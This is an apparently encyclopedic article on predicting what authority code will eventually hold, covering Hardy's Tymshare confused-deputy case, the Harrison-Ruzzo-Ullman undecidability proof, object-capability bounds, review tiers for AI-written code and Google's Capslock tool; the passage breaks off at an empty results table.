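# Determining in advance what authority a piece of code will eventually hold

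## What it means to predict a program's authority

A program's authority is all the effects it can cause, such as changing files, calling services and starting other programs. Developers usually review code when someone writes it, but much of what the code can do depends on other people's later decisions about which programs will call it, which accounts those programs will run under and what extra rights they will have. Predicting a program's authority means estimating, at the time of writing, everything the code will be able to do over some later period. The problem belongs to access control, the part of computer security that deals with who may do what to which resource. It also matters for code review, because many organisations decide how closely to check a change based on how much harm it could do.

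### The compiler at Tymshare

The classic case is an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Norm Hardy described it about eleven years later in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), with some inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory that came to be called SYSX. A customer running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and the compiler would write to that file. Tymshare's engineers then made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To let it write there, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed a program to write files in its own directory.

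SYSX also held BILL, the file of billing information. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler asked to open BILL for writing, the operating system found that the compiler had a licence and opened the file. The debugging output then replaced the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes to the output code and rejected them all. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write in SYSX, but that name didn't exist when the code was written, and someone with proper access to the directory might want output there. A check for the name BILL would protect only one of several sensitive files, and Tymshare would have had to edit the compiler whenever anyone added another sensitive file.

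Nobody had changed the output code that did the damage. He concluded that it had been correct when its author wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare added the licence.

Hardy also asked how anyone could foresee such a problem. The answer depends on when they inspect the code. Once the compiler had its licence, an engineer could have found the problem by checking every place where the compiler wrote a file and asking who chose the file's name. Hardy thought it would have taken exactly that, and added that even with the full list, the right correction was unclear. The same inspection would have found nothing when the programmer wrote the output code, because a customer could then use the code only to write where that customer could already write.

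Tymshare's first repair was a new system call that let a program choose whether to use the customer's authority or its own for a given request. Some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority. The rule for when a program might open a file also kept growing, until Hardy counted fourteen "ands" and "ors" in it. Each new clause either widened access and opened holes in programs that had been secure, or narrowed it and broke programs that had worked. The problem therefore extended beyond the compiler, since one edit to a general rule could change the authority of many programs whose code stayed the same. Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with object capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a resource and give the right to use it.

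### Permission and authority

The customer at Tymshare had no right to write to BILL but wrote to it anyway, without breaking any rule of the operating system. Describing this requires distinguishing permission from authority, which are near synonyms in ordinary English. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) defines permission as what a program may do directly to the objects it has access to, and authority as all the effects it can cause, directly or through other programs it is allowed to deal with.

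They illustrate the difference between permission and authority with two programs, Alice and Bob, and a Unix system file, /etc/passwd. Alice has permission to read the file and Bob does not, but if Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read it. Bob's authority depends on both the arrangement of permissions (Alice may read the file and may talk to Bob) and Alice's behaviour (she passes the text on). Similarly, the Tymshare customer had permission to run the compiler but not to write to BILL, and the licence gave the customer authority to write to BILL through the compiler.

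The distinction between permission and authority still confuses specialists. Nicol (2026), in *Permity*, a thread on a mailing list about capability systems, proposed new words for the two because the old ones were so easy to confuse. Alan Karp replied that permission is the ability to invoke something and authority is the effects of invoking it. If the called object changes its behaviour, the caller's authority changes too, although the caller's permission stays the same. In Karp's example, only a web server and its administrator have permission to read the file that holds the home page, but anyone who requests the page sees the file's contents. A check of permissions alone would wrongly suggest that the file is a safe place for secrets.

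Another member of the list, Matt Rice, objected that "authority" sounds like authorisation, and preferred "ability" for effects that nobody approved. The objection is fair, but decades of literature use "authority" for those effects too. In that sense, the Tymshare customer had authority over the billing file even though no one meant to grant it.

Intention does matter when judging risk. *The Confused Deputy* takes its title from the compiler, which acted for both the customer and Tymshare and had no means of keeping their authority apart. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) formally defines a confused deputy as a case in which a user lacks a privilege that the deputy has, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a consequence. Adding the licence gave the compiler such a privilege. But the definition also fits the compiler's normal use, when a customer runs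 it and it writes to STAT as Tymshare wanted. Mark Miller's account in the cap-talk thread handles this better because it treats a confused deputy as one kind of excess-authority bug, in which someone holds more authority than anyone intended. An estimate of authority is therefore only half of a judgement about risk, since somebody still has to say which effects are acceptable.

### What an analyst can bound

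Miller and Shapiro also ask what Bob's authority will eventually be, once permissions have moved around and programs have acted. They hold that nobody can predict this in general, but that a conservative calculation can give a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, sets out the possible calculations as nested sets:

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

EA is eventual authority. TA is a bound on EA computed from the arrangement of permissions alone, as if every program were hostile. BA is a tighter bound that also takes account of how some of the programs behave. Miller classes EA as intractable, because it depends on what programs do, and TA as easy. Any effect outside TA or BA is also outside EA, so either bound can safely be used to rule an effect out. A forecast of permissions alone can't, because it omits everything that Bob could do through Alice. Under some rules for passing permissions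 on, no algorithm can settle even the narrower question of who will get a permission. TA is so large, however, that relying on it means rejecting many harmless arrangements.

These guarantees depend on the analyst knowing the actual starting permissions and the rules by which they can change. The author of Tymshare's output code knew neither. An analyst could have treated the engineers who granted licences as part of the system. The bound would then have covered the accident, but it would also have included, as possibly accessible, almost any file those engineers could grant access to.

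How a program receives its resources affects how precisely its authority can be predicted. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that both copy one file to another. A user of `cp` passes it two file names, which are only strings, and `cp` must open the files itself. To do this for any names the user might type, it needs the user's authority over the whole file system. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens both files and hands `cat` the open connections, which are all it needs. An analyst can therefore put a narrow limit on what `cat` requires for this job from the command alone. The analyst can say only that `cp` needs whatever authority the person running it has, and that person may not be known when the program is written. Tymshare's debugging option worked like `cp`.

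### A working model

The model that follows is this reference's own. Call a piece of code *c*. A deployment, *d*, is one setting in which the code runs: the program that contains it, the callers and inputs it gets, the rights it runs with, and the other programs it can reach. Write A(*c*, *d*, *t*) for the set of effects that the code can cause in deployment *d* at time *t*, and D(*t*) for all the deployments that exist at that time. The code's eventual authority over a period of length *T* is then

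E(*c*, *T*) = ⋃ A(*c*, *d*, *t*), for every *t* from 0 to *T* and every *d* in D(*t*).

A piece of code's eventual authority is everything the code can do in any of its deployments at any moment of the period. If someone edits the code itself, the edited version counts as new code and needs its own estimate. Miller and Shapiro use "eventual authority" for one program's access to one object within a single system. In the model, the term also covers code that may run in thousands of systems at once.

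Because the set is a union, it can only grow as the period gets longer. An estimate therefore means little without a stated period, since almost any useful function may end up somewhere sensitive over a long enough time. E also doesn't reflect how frequent or likely a deployment was, so one deployment with administrator rights adds as much to E as ten thousand would.

Applied to Tymshare, the model gives this:

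| Term | When the author wrote the output code | When the customer overwrote BILL |
|---|---|---|
| The code | Writes text to a file that the customer names | The same |
| The program around it | The compiler | The compiler, which now also collects statistics |
| Its home directory | Not yet called SYSX | SYSX |
| The rights it runs with | The customer's | The customer's, plus the right to write in SYSX |
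| Files it can overwrite | Those the customer could already write to | Those, and also STAT, BILL and other files in SYSX |

On the day of writing, the author knows the first row completely and can find out the present state of the rest. The author does not know D(*t*) for any later date, the rights attached to each later deployment, or the future behaviour of the programs that the code will call. If the code is a published library, the author cannot see all of its present uses either, because companies use it inside private programs.

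### How an estimate goes wrong

A programmer might write a small function that saves text to a file whose name the caller supplies. If the function is for a command-line tool, where people type the names of their own files, a reviewer could reasonably judge it harmless.

The estimate can fail when someone reuses the function in a new program. For example, a developer might import it into a web service where strangers supply the file names. The function's behavior has not changed, but D has a new member in which the person choosing the file has no right to choose it.

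The prediction can also fail without a new program, when someone changes the privileges of an existing deployment, as happened at Tymshare. Karp's remark points to a variant that would not appear in a log of permission changes, in which the program keeps the same permissions but a service it calls starts doing more on request.

Or the function may end up on a privileged path, a chain of calls or loaded libraries that runs with more rights than an ordinary user's program. For example, if a software installer runs as administrator and uses a logging library, and a new version of that library calls the function to save its logs, the function will run with administrator rights. The installer's developers chose the logging library but may never have heard of the function, and the library's developers may not know that any installer uses their library. This overlaps with ordinary reuse, but here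 the function gets its extra rights through intermediaries, so no one may ever decide to grant them.

Four methods supply parts of the missing information. Static analysis examines code without running it, often with a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. It can list the privileged operations the code can reach, such as writing files or using the network. Taint tracking follows untrusted data from where it enters a program (the source) to where it could do harm (the sink). It would have connected the file name that the Tymshare customer typed to the compiler's request to open a file for writing. That finding would have been accurate but no cause for concern before the licence, since text editors and compilers all write to files that users name.

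The other two methods examine the code's surroundings. A dependency graph maps which packages or libraries rely on which others, directly or through intermediaries, and so partly shows where code is deployed today. Ownership metadata records who is responsible for a piece of code or a service, and often how important the service is, which helps an organisation judge what is at stake in a deployment. All four methods describe the code and its surroundings at the time of the analysis, so using them to forecast requires an assumption about what will change.

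### Why the estimate has to come early

When an organisation deliberately grants new rights to a program it maintains, examining the program at that point is sound practice and takes less work than guessing years ahead. Tymshare, for example, could have examined the compiler when it granted the licence, with far better information than the author ever had. Waiting works less well where no one makes a deliberate grant, as on the privileged path, or where the person who changes the rights has never read the code. It also doesn't help reviewers decide on the first day how much of their time a change deserves.

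That time has become scarce. By September 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out coding tasks with little supervision, started over 40% of pull requests (proposed changes submitted for others to check) on GitHub, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. At Google, the share of new code generated by AI rose from 25% in 2024 to 75% in April 2026, according to the chief executive's figures in Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The software company JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. On average, they estimated that about 47% of their work code was generated entirely by agents, according to ITmedia's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？*.

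Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard measured how coding agents affect code review, using work records from more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. After companies introduced agents, they produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The share of requests in which reviewers demanded changes nearly doubled, and the companies put 14% more of their employees on review, but the rate at which they completed planned tasks and features did not measurably change. Agents wrote 23.3% of the review comments, so people still did most of the checking, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*.

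An MIT and Wharton School study of over 100,000 GitHub developers shows the same pattern with larger numbers. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%, as IT Brew reported in *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*. The gap could also come from testing or deployment. The Harvard figures are better evidence about review because they measure review time directly.

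In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that as the volume of code at Meta grew, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta responded with RADAR, a system that sorts changes by who or what wrote them, scores their risk and lets some low-risk ones through after automated review.

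This sorting produces review tiers, levels of scrutiny that rise with the harm a change could do. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues for tiers because agents can work no faster than people read if a person must review every line, and because one model's approval of another's code provides little independent evidence. Under its proposal, a high-risk change might need static analysis, tests from both people and machines, dependency checks, a check of who owns the code, and a trial release to a few users. A correction to the documentation would need much less. Half of the 203 developers who answered the relevant question in *From Delegation to Action Approval* already required extra human review for high-risk changes.

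*The End of Code Review* (2026) is far more radical, arguing that agents should replace human inspection altogether because they can serve every purpose of review at lower cost. It still calls for human review when an agent reports uncertainty or a change crosses an explicit risk threshold. The two papers disagree about who should review changes, but both need a person or an agent to judge how dangerous a change is before anyone has used it. For a function that other programs will call, this amounts to predicting its authority.

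### The price of guessing high or low

A forecast can include authority the code will never hold, which is an over-estimate, or omit authority it will come to hold, which is an under-estimate. One forecast can make both errors, for instance by including network access that the code never gets and omitting a right to write system files that it later gets.

Miller's objection to very wide bounds also applies to review. If reviewers put every function that could conceivably end up somewhere sensitive in the top tier, nearly every function will be there, and the tier won't help them decide which ones to examine closely. The rarity of serious cases makes this worse. Suppose, for illustration, that an organisation makes 1,000 changes a week and that 20 of them will one day hold dangerous authority. A method that catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 30% of the rest sends 312 changes to close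 review. Only 18 of the 312, about one in seventeen, belong there, and two dangerous changes still get only a light check.

Over-estimates can also weaken the scrutiny they were meant to ensure. *The End of Code Review* warns that a growing queue turns review into a formality performed under time pressure. A reviewer who has approved sixteen harmless changes may not read the seventeenth carefully. A team could reasonably accept a few more misses to keep the queue short enough for people to read.

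How many more over-estimates to accept depends on how much harm an under-estimate does. This is hard to judge because the two errors do harm at different times. An over-estimate delays authors and reviewers within days, and a manager can measure the delay. An under-estimate does no harm at first. The code works, as the debugging option at Tymshare did, and the loss comes only after someone else changes the code's surroundings, perhaps years after the original review. An organisation that adjusts its tiers in response to complaints will therefore be responding mostly to delays.

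## The 1976 proof about predicting access rights

An exact forecast would avoid both errors. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied a narrower task, predicting who could ever obtain a given right, and proved that no algorithm can do it for every system. They considered only permissions, not what programs do with them, so their proof limits even the simpler part of a forecast. As Miller points out, the proof shows that some rules for passing on permissions make the prediction impossible for any algorithm, and that such rules are very easy to design. Readers often mistake this for a proof that nobody can ever make such a prediction.

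### A table of rights and the rules for changing it

The model contains subjects, such as users or running programs, and objects, such as files. Every subject is also an object, because one program can have rights over another. An access matrix records the rights held at a given moment. It has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell lists that subject's rights to that object.

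Only commands can change the matrix. A command takes some subjects and objects as parameters and tests whether certain rights are in certain cells. If they all are, it carries out a fixed list of primitive operations. The six primitive operations are entering a right into a cell, deleting a right from a cell, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. A command can test that a right is present but not that it is absent, and it contains no loops or branches. Harrison and colleagues kept commands this simple to avoid building general computing power into the model. Commands can run in any order because people change privileges at unpredictable times in real systems.

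A small example, adapted from theirs, has two users, Sam and Joe, and these commands:

- `CREATE(user, file)` creates a file and makes the user its owner.
- `CONFER_READ(owner, friend, file)` checks that the first user owns the file, then gives the second user the right to read it. `CONFER_WRITE` does the same for writing.

Sam creates a file, Data, and lets Joe write to it. The matrix is now:

| | Sam | Joe | Data |
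|---|---|---|---|
| **Sam** | | | own |
| **Joe** | | | write |

Sam could let Joe read Data at any time. If Sam chooses not to, Joe can never read it, because only an owner can grant rights and Joe cannot become the owner.

Suppose the system's designers now add a command, `CLAIM(user, file)`, which makes a user the owner of any file they can write to. They might reason that a person who can overwrite a file already controls its contents. Joe can then run `CLAIM(Joe, Data)`, followed by `CONFER_READ(Joe, Joe, Data)`, and read the file. Adding the command made this possible without itself changing any cell in the matrix.

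In the 1976 model, a command leaks a right when it adds that right to a matrix cell that did not contain it. This counts as a leak even if the same command then deletes the right, since a real program could copy a file's contents before the deletion. A starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands leaks that right, and otherwise it is safe. The safety question is whether a given matrix is safe for a given right.

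A leak in this sense may be harmless, as when Sam decided to let Joe write to Data. Harrison and colleagues therefore advised deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before asking whether a right can leak, which is why the example set aside what Sam might do. The question usually has to name a particular file as well, because Joe can always create a new file and give himself the right to read it, which is technically a leak.

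### Why no algorithm works for every system

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Harrison and colleagues proved safety undecidable by showing that an access matrix can simulate a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer.

A Turing machine works on an unlimited tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell and, depending on that symbol and its current state, writes a new symbol, changes state and moves one cell left or right. No algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach a chosen final state.

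In the imitation, each cell of the tape becomes a subject that owns the next one along. The symbols and states become rights. If a cell holds the symbol X, its subject has the right X to itself, and the subject for the cell that the machine is reading also has a right that stands for the machine's state. For a tape that reads W, X, Y, Z, with the machine in state *q* at the second cell, the matrix is:

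| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s1** | W | own | | |
| **s2** | | X, *q* | own | |
| **s3** | | | Y | own |
| **s4** | | | | Z, end |

Suppose the machine has the rule "in state *q*, on reading X, write Y, change to state *p* and move left". The matching command checks that s1 owns s2 and that s2 has the rights X and *q* to itself. It then replaces those two rights with Y and gives s1 the right *p* to itself. When the machine moves right past the end of the tape, a command creates another subject. At most one command can run at any point, so the matrix reproduces the machine's steps exactly.

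The right that stands for the final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety for every system would therefore decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do. The commands need no loops because the system can run them repeatedly, and creating subjects provides the unlimited tape.

Choosing a different algorithm for each system doesn't avoid the problem. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any other machine from a description on their tape. Harrison and colleagues designed a single system that imitates one of these. Its list of commands is fixed, but no algorithm can answer the safety question for it for every starting matrix.

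### Systems that an algorithm can handle

Safety becomes decidable if each command performs only one primitive operation. The proof shows that the shortest sequence of commands that leads to a leak can't be very long.

Deletions seem unnecessary in such a sequence, since no command tests for the absence of a right and extra rights never stop a command from running. Most creations are unnecessary too. A command that creates an object can't also give anyone rights to it, so the object starts out with nothing that distinguishes it. Later commands could have used an existing subject in its place. At most one new subject is needed, in case the matrix began with none. Everything else in the sequence enters a right into a cell that lacked it, and there are only so many cells to fill. With *g* kinds of right, |S| subjects and |O| objects, the sequence has at most

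*g*(|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) + 1

steps. For three rights, two subjects and four objects (the two subjects and two files), that is 3 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 46. An algorithm can try every sequence up to this length, and Harrison and colleagues noted that a cleverer method is reasonably fast for any fixed list of commands. If the algorithm must accept any list of commands as part of its input, the problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

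They also noticed that anyone who finds a leak can prove it with a short list of the commands that produce it. But they thought no method of proof could guarantee a similarly short demonstration that a matrix is safe.

*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, uses a system with one subject to illustrate a mistake in the argument about deletions. The subject starts with a right to itself, which one command removes and another enters. The right cannot leak at first because the only cell already contains it. But removing the right and entering it again counts as a leak under the 1976 definition, so the leak depends on the deletion. The corrected proof allows for longer sequences, raising the limit in the example with three rights from 46 steps to 88. The problem remains decidable.

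Tripunitara and Li prefer a definition under which a system is unsafe only if a right can appear in a cell that lacked it at the start. They argue that Harrison and colleagues probably meant this, and under it the original proof and the figure of 46 are correct. This definition also suits forecasting better, because regaining a right doesn't add to the total rights someone holds over a period. The general problem is still undecidable under it.

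Tripunitara and Li found a second mistake, in a method for turning questions about one particular object into questions about a right in general. Among other flaws, the method assumes that the object already exists, but many programs create their configuration files the first time they run. Tripunitara and Li gave a separate proof that the question about a particular object is also undecidable.

The restriction to one operation per command excludes most real systems. Even `CREATE` in the example with Sam and Joe performs two operations, since it creates a file and records its owner. Harrison and colleagues admitted that systems that meet this restriction are not very realistic.

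Banning the creation of new subjects and objects also makes safety decidable, because the number of possible matrices is then finite. With three rights, two subjects and four objects, there are 24 possible entries, each present or absent. That gives about 16.8 million matrices, which a computer can search. With 20 subjects and 100 objects, there are 6,000 possible entries, and the number of matrices has more than 1,800 digits. Harrison and colleagues proved that this version is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. All known methods for such problems can take exponential time. Safety is therefore decidable in principle on a real computer, because its memory is limited, but it can still be hard to decide in practice.

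Other restrictions make safety much easier to decide. The take-grant model represents a system as a graph, in which arrows show who has which rights over what. If Joe has the "take" right over Sam, he can acquire any right that Sam has. If Sam has the "grant" right over Joe, she can pass her rights to him. Two further rules let subjects create objects and give up rights. In 1977 Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder published an algorithm that decides safety in this model in linear time, that is, in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects can create any number of new objects.

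The algorithm is fast because it only has to search for connections. When everything in the graph is a subject, someone can acquire a right if a chain of take and grant arrows, pointing in either direction, joins them to someone who has it and everyone along the chain cooperates. However, the model can express few policies. For example, it can't directly express a company's rule that two managers must approve each grant.

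Safety is also decidable in a scheme that Scott Graham and Peter Denning published in 1972, in which owners control access to their objects, as in many file systems. The time needed to decide it grows with the cube of the input's size.

Sometimes no algorithm is necessary. In an example from Tripunitara and Li, a user owns a file, but nobody yet has the right to read anything. The only command that grants this right requires the person granting it to have it already, so nobody will ever get it. Harrison and colleagues stressed that their theorem does not rule out such proofs. They compared it to the result that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, even though programming language designers still prove that particular grammars are not.

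### Predicting what programs do

The access matrix shows that a program may write to a file, but not whether it ever will or at whose request. That depends on the program's behaviour, and Rice's theorem limits what can be predicted about behaviour. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property that some programs have and others lack.

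Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. A programmer could take any program, P, and write a second program that simulates P without letting it touch any files, then deletes a file if P finishes. Running the tool on the second program would reveal whether P ever finishes. No algorithm can determine that for every program, so the tool can't exist.

The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains an instruction to delete a file. If a language provides only one such instruction, and neither the program nor anything it loads contains it, the program can't delete files. A tool that flags every program in which the instruction appears will therefore miss nothing, but it will also flag programs in which the instruction never runs. Static analysis often accepts this trade-off.

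Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, obtain similar results for AI agents that combine a language model with a general-purpose computer. No algorithm can predict in every case whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If the agent's context and running time are limited, the question becomes decidable but is PSPACE-complete. They also show that agents that are provably safe alone can behave unsafely as a group. Libraries present the same difficulty, since a proof about one component may not hold once a developer combines it with others.

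### Four versions of the same estimate

Miller's nested bounds were informal. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) defines them precisely for a small object-oriented language. It adds the notion of current authority and defines two bounds on eventual authority. The topological bound corresponds to Miller's TA, which ignores what programs do, and the behavioural bound corresponds to his tighter BA.

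An example with two objects is enough to show how the four estimates differ. Suppose a "saver" object has a reference to a file. It writes text to the file on request, but only when its internal switch is on, and the switch is currently off.

| Estimate | What it takes into account | Does the saver have authority over the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Current authority | The present state | No, because the switch is off |
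| Eventual authority | Every state that the actual program can reach | Only if the program can turn the switch on |
| Behavioural bound | Every state that a given description of the program allows | No, if the description rules out turning the switch on |
| Topological bound | Everything that the references allow, whatever the code does | Possibly, because the saver has a reference to the file |

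If the program turns the switch on at the end of some calculation, finding the saver's eventual authority means finding out whether the calculation ever ends, which is undecidable in general. The topological bound avoids the question by assuming that anything might turn the switch on. The behavioural bound can rule out the switch ever being turned on, but only if the program fits its description.

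Koepe (2019) gives the formal definitions in *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* and states that condition explicitly. Eventual authority is guaranteed to lie inside the behavioural bound only if the description allows every step the program can take. If a developer later adds a line that turns the switch on, the old bound no longer applies, even though the saver's own code hasn't changed.

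Bob has authority without permission, and Koepe also describes the reverse. An object has permission without authority if it has a reference to another object but contains no code that changes that object.

The formal definitions are narrower than the everyday idea of authority. They cover only changes to an object, so under them someone who learns a secret file's contents through another program gains no authority over the file. They also cover only objects that exist in the starting state, so an estimate made before Tymshare had a billing file could not have included that file, however well the analyst understood the compiler.

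Ignoring behaviour can lead to serious over-estimates of authority. Suppose Alice gives Bob access to a file through a small forwarding program that she can switch off. Once she does, the program passes nothing on, but the references still connect Bob to the file, so a purely topological analysis will report that he may be able to reach it. According to Miller, such reasoning led researchers to "prove" that capability systems could not withdraw access once it was granted, although programmers had been building programs that withdrew it.

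### Undecidable questions and missing facts

An analyst trying to predict a piece of code's eventual authority faces two separate obstacles. In the model from the previous section, eventual authority combines what the code can do in each of its deployments. The analyst may be unable to work out what the code can do in one deployment, even with complete information about it, because the question can be undecidable. The analyst also cannot list all the deployments, because many of the future callers and grants do not exist yet.

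For a reused library, the missing information usually matters more. Even if a machine could correctly answer every safety question, which the theorem rules out, the library's author would still have to describe the starting rights and commands in each future deployment, and nobody knows them. At Tymshare, such a machine would have classified the debugging code as harmless, which would have been correct until the engineers granted the compiler its licence.

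Many library functions, such as one that writes text to a file the caller names, are also so simple that undecidability hardly affects them.

The 1976 model accounts for some future changes. Its commands can create new subjects, and the safety question covers every order in which the commands might run. If an organisation's rules for granting rights were complete and never changed, a proof of safety would cover even users who had not joined yet. But organisations do change their rules. `CLAIM` alone reversed the answer about Joe, and Tymshare's engineers kept adding clauses to their rule for opening files.

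Undecidability matters more for a library that runs code supplied by its callers, such as a plug-in loader. Even with a full list of deployments, an analyst would have to predict the behaviour of arbitrary programs. The library's author can at least see this danger when writing the code, and can warn that the library may do anything the program containing it can do. The simple file-writing function contains no comparable sign to alert its author.

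Whichever obstacle applies, an analyst can always get a safe upper bound by assuming that the code can cause every effect that any program could cause. This estimate omits nothing, but it is the same for all code and so is useless for sorting changes into tiers.

A conditional bound can be more useful. An author may be able to prove that, for any caller, a function affects only the objects that caller passes to it. The proof requires no knowledge of future deployments, and a developer who later uses the function can work out what it will be able to do in the new program. The first reviewer still can't tell from the proof whether some caller will pass the function a temporary file or a company's billing records.

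How easily an author can prove such a bound depends on the language. In an object-capability language, code can affect only objects it has references to, and it can get new references only by creating objects or through existing connections, so an analyst can find a bound by tracing references. Most languages give code other ways to affect objects. Miller and Shapiro exclude ordinary Java from the object-capability model, for example, because its shared static variables let objects affect one another without a reference between them. Koepe reports that object capabilities are still not widely used, mainly because programmers find global and static variables convenient. If a language lets any function open a file by name, a function's parameters don't limit what it can access, so an analyst has to examine its code and everything it calls.

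## Capslock and static analysis

Capslock, a free tool from Google, automates this kind of examination for packages written in the programming language Go. Google announced it in September 2023 and suggested using it to compare libraries, to decide which code to audit first and to notice when an update gives a library new powers. Capslock needs only source code, so a reviewer can run it on a new function before the function has any users.

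### How Capslock finds package capabilities

Go programs usually reach files, networks and other programs through the standard library, the packages that come with the language. Google has labelled the standard-library functions that perform privileged operations. Capslock builds a call graph of a package and everything it depends on, then follows the calls from each of the package's functions. If a chain of calls ends at a labelled function, Capslock reports the label as one of the package's capabilities, with an example of the chain. Unlike an object capability, a package capability only describes the code and doesn't give anyone the right to use anything.

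Google labels whole standard-library packages and then overrides the label for particular functions. Everything in the `os` package, for instance, starts with a general operating-system label, but `os.Chown`, which changes a file's owner, has the label for files. The main labels are:

| Label | What the code can do |
|---|---|
| `FILES` | Read, write, create or delete files, or change who may use them |
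| `NETWORK` | Connect to other machines or accept connections |
| `EXEC` | Start other programs |
| `READ_SYSTEM_STATE` | Read environment variables, process details and similar information |
| `MODIFY_SYSTEM_STATE` | Change environment variables, the working directory and similar settings |
| `SYSTEM_CALLS` | Make requests directly to the operating system |

Suppose that a package called `tidytable` (an invented example) prints rows of text in neat columns. A program that calls `tidytable.Print` can specify a page width. If it doesn't, `tidytable` asks a small library, `termsize`, how wide the user's terminal is, and `termsize` finds out by starting the Unix program `stty`. In the format of Google's *Examples*, Capslock's report on `tidytable` would include:

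```
CAPABILITY_EXEC: 1 calls
0 direct, 1 transitive
Example callpath: tidytable.Print termsize.Width termsize.askStty (*os/exec.Cmd).Run
```

"Transitive" means that the package reaches the operation through a dependency. Someone who read only `tidytable`'s code would see text handling and a call to a harmless-sounding function named `Width`. The report points the reviewer to `askStty`, where they can check which program it starts. They might accept it, or ask the author to require every caller to supply a width.

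Capslock can start other programs, through a library that it uses to load source code. Google also analysed a function from an attack in August 2022, in which someone copied thousands of GitHub repositories and added malicious code to the copies. The function sent a machine's environment variables to a server and ran whatever commands came back. Capslock reports eight labels for it, six of which also appear in its report on itself. A reviewer can therefore use the labels to find the right lines, but still has to know what the package is for, because a package that only formats text, unlike a tool that loads source code, usually has no reason to start other programs.

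### How often packages gain capabilities

In 2024 Google began publishing Capslock's results on deps.dev, its website about open-source packages. McClintock and Dethridge reported in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev* that less than 2% of version updates gave a package a new capability. They also found that 9% of Go packages had a transitive dependency that used `os/exec`, the standard-library package for starting programs.

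At under 2% per update, a report on today's version is a good guide to the next one. It is a weaker guide to the distant future. If the rate were exactly 2% and updates were independent, the chance of at least one new capability in 50 updates would be

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or about 64%. At a rate of 1% it would be 39%.

The chance also depends on how much packages vary in how often they add capabilities. Suppose one package in ten adds a capability in 20% of its updates and the rest never do. The average is still 2%, but after 50 updates each, only about 10% of packages will have gained a capability. The 64% figure therefore probably overstates the risk for one package over 50 updates. It better fits a program with 50 dependencies that each release one update, although some of them may share a library, so their changes wouldn't be fully independent.

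### Where the reports go wrong

Capslock treats every part of a function as code that might run. If a program always gives `tidytable.Print` a width, `stty` never starts, but Capslock still reports that the program can start other programs. Google's *Caveats* describes a similar over-estimate from dynamic dispatch, in which the function that runs depends on an object's run-time type. If `tidytable` sends its output to any object with a `Write` method, Capslock determines which types that object could have, and may include a network connection even if no caller on that path supplies one.

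Some code is too hard for Capslock to follow. Reflection lets a program create and use objects whose types it determines only while running. Native code, written in C or assembly, lies outside the Go source that Capslock analyses. Go's `unsafe` package lets a program overwrite its own memory, which could in principle make the program do anything. Capslock labels each of these separately, except for uses of reflection that it can determine are harmless. A label means that the list of capabilities may be incomplete. Without it, a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the code lacks a capability.

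Capslock doesn't warn about the data races that can make a Go program behave arbitrarily. A data race occurs when two parts of a program use the same value at once and at least one of them changes it.

The results also depend on the platform, because Go can compile different files for different operating systems. The Windows version of `termsize` might get the width through a Windows system call instead of starting a program. An analysis for Windows would then correctly omit `EXEC`, but a reviewer who relied on it would wrongly conclude that `termsize` doesn't start programs on customers' Linux machines.

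### How complete call graphs are

Researchers judge a call graph by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of a program's possible calls that the graph includes, and precision is the share of the graph's calls that are possible. Low recall makes an analysis underestimate what code can do, and low precision makes it overestimate. No algorithm can list every possible call for every program, so researchers run a program on many inputs and compare the graph with the calls they observe.

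Helm, Keidel and colleagues (2024), in *Total Recall?*, did this for four Java programs. The results for Batik, a toolkit for vector images, show how much the two measures can conflict. Class-hierarchy analysis assumes that a call could go to any method that fits the declared type of the object. Control-flow analysis tries to work out which objects can actually reach each call. For one analysis framework, OPAL, the results were:

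| Method | Precision, calls | Recall, calls | Precision, functions reached | Recall, functions reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
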